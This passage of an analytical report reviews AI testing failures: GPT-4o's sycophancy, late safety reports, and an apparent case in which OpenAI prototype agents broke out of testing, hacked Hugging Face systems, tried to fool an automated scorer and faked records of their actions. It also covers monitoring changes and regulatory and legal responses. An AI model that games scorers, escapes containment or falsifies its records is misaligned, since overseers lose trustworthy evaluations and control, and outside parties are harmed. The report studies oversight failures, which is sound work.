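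OpenAI initially wrote, in July, that the models had been after the test's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway. Trying to fool the scorer is more worrying than looking for answers, because a model that does so could also make other tests unreliable.

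Wijk and colleagues took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they pointed out. It was more limiting that they could not run the prototype that had led the attack, and that the agreed scope excluded safeguards, OpenAI's response and its planned repairs. Because of those exclusions, their work can't show whether the new protections are good enough.

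They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agents' actions, though every case they found was a small and obvious trial.

The investigation offers rare direct evidence of how extra time helps. OpenAI had planned for it to last two days, then invited the team back twice. Wijk and colleagues report that each additional visit substantially deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report. OpenAI also gave them more transcripts and let them run more analysis on the later visits, so the extra days weren't the only reason their understanding improved.

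The breach shows that testing can harm outsiders. A check at release would not have covered the prototype, because OpenAI never meant to release it. The breach is weaker evidence about how OpenAI's products behave. In the company's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But OpenAI designed those experiments after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

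### Which failures more time would have fixed

"Inadequate testing" covers several different failures in these cases, and a longer testing window would have fixed few of them.

| Failure | Where it happened | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| No test | No launch test for sycophancy in GPT-4o | Only if staff had used it to write one |
| Wrong test | The GPT-4o trial that measured approval; impossible tasks in the cyberattack test | No; running the same test for longer could have made things worse |
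| Ignored warning | Expert staff's unease about GPT-4o; the alert of 27 June | Possibly for GPT-4o; in June, staff needed to stop the test |
| Test too late | Checks on the prototype's conduct and on its containment | Only if the work had started earlier |
| Results late or unpublished | Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 | Possibly for Gemini; not for GPT-4.1 |

The warning about GPT-4o is the strongest argument for more time. Staff who felt that something was slightly off could have spent another week working out what it was, then written a test for it. But OpenAI would still have had to delay the launch over a vague worry, despite good test results.

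It is harder to tell whether a delay would have helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Google hadn't finished testing, three more weeks before launch might have been enough. If it had finished and was holding back the results, a delay would have helped only if Google also changed its publication policy. Extra time would not have produced a report on GPT-4.1, because OpenAI had decided not to publish one.

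In the Hugging Face case, more days of the same test would have increased the danger, because OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked on a task. The company needed to react faster and to check earlier whether the models would respect limits. OpenAI calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods knowing about this attack, and the next one may look different. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter containment and monitoring all help, but that none solves the problem of containing something much smarter than its makers.

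All four cases became public, so they can't show how common each failure is. Flattery and missing reports are easy for users and journalists, respectively, to notice. But a model that gives slightly too much help with a biological weapon might never attract attention, even if a longer test would have revealed the problem.

### What changed at the companies

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely. It added tests for sycophancy, planned to let some volunteers try updates early, and promised to give more weight to expert staff's impressions. These changes address the right faults, but they applied to product launches and did not cover warnings that came up during research, such as the alert in June 2026.

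The response to the Hugging Face breach was much larger. OpenAI shut down the prototype, restricted its research systems' network access and expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning. It accepted that the stricter controls would slow its research. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. The breach also contributed to the first of the company's two pauses in training.

OpenAI also set a new rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. Staff on duty in June knew that the activity was real and let it continue, so a rule like this might have prevented the breach. But OpenAI still fell short of its target in September, when it was slow to stop the agent that reached an outside chatbot.

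The breach helped outside evaluators too, since Anthropic and OpenAI promised embedded assessments soon afterwards. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support, which is much weaker than giving evaluators access.

### Governments and courts

US lawmakers cited the breach as evidence that AI systems can evade human control. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Act is weakest during testing, which is when the harm occurred.

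Nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, Claims Journal reported that month. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The suit therefore challenges frontier development in general, and winning it would take much more than proof that one company skipped a test. The court has not yet ruled.

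The US government can act quickly against a released model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release in June, using an export-control directive and citing national security. The department's stated concern was what the model could do, and Anthropic had published an extensive release report.

By contrast, the companies that published late or not at all suffered little beyond criticism. Google received bad press and an open letter but kept Gemini 2.5 Pro on the market. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report and added it to ChatGPT a month later. The companies' pledges were voluntary, and California's law came after both models' release. SemiAnalysis counted 813 Chinese releases without any safety disclosure, and its count is one of the few public consequences they have had so far.
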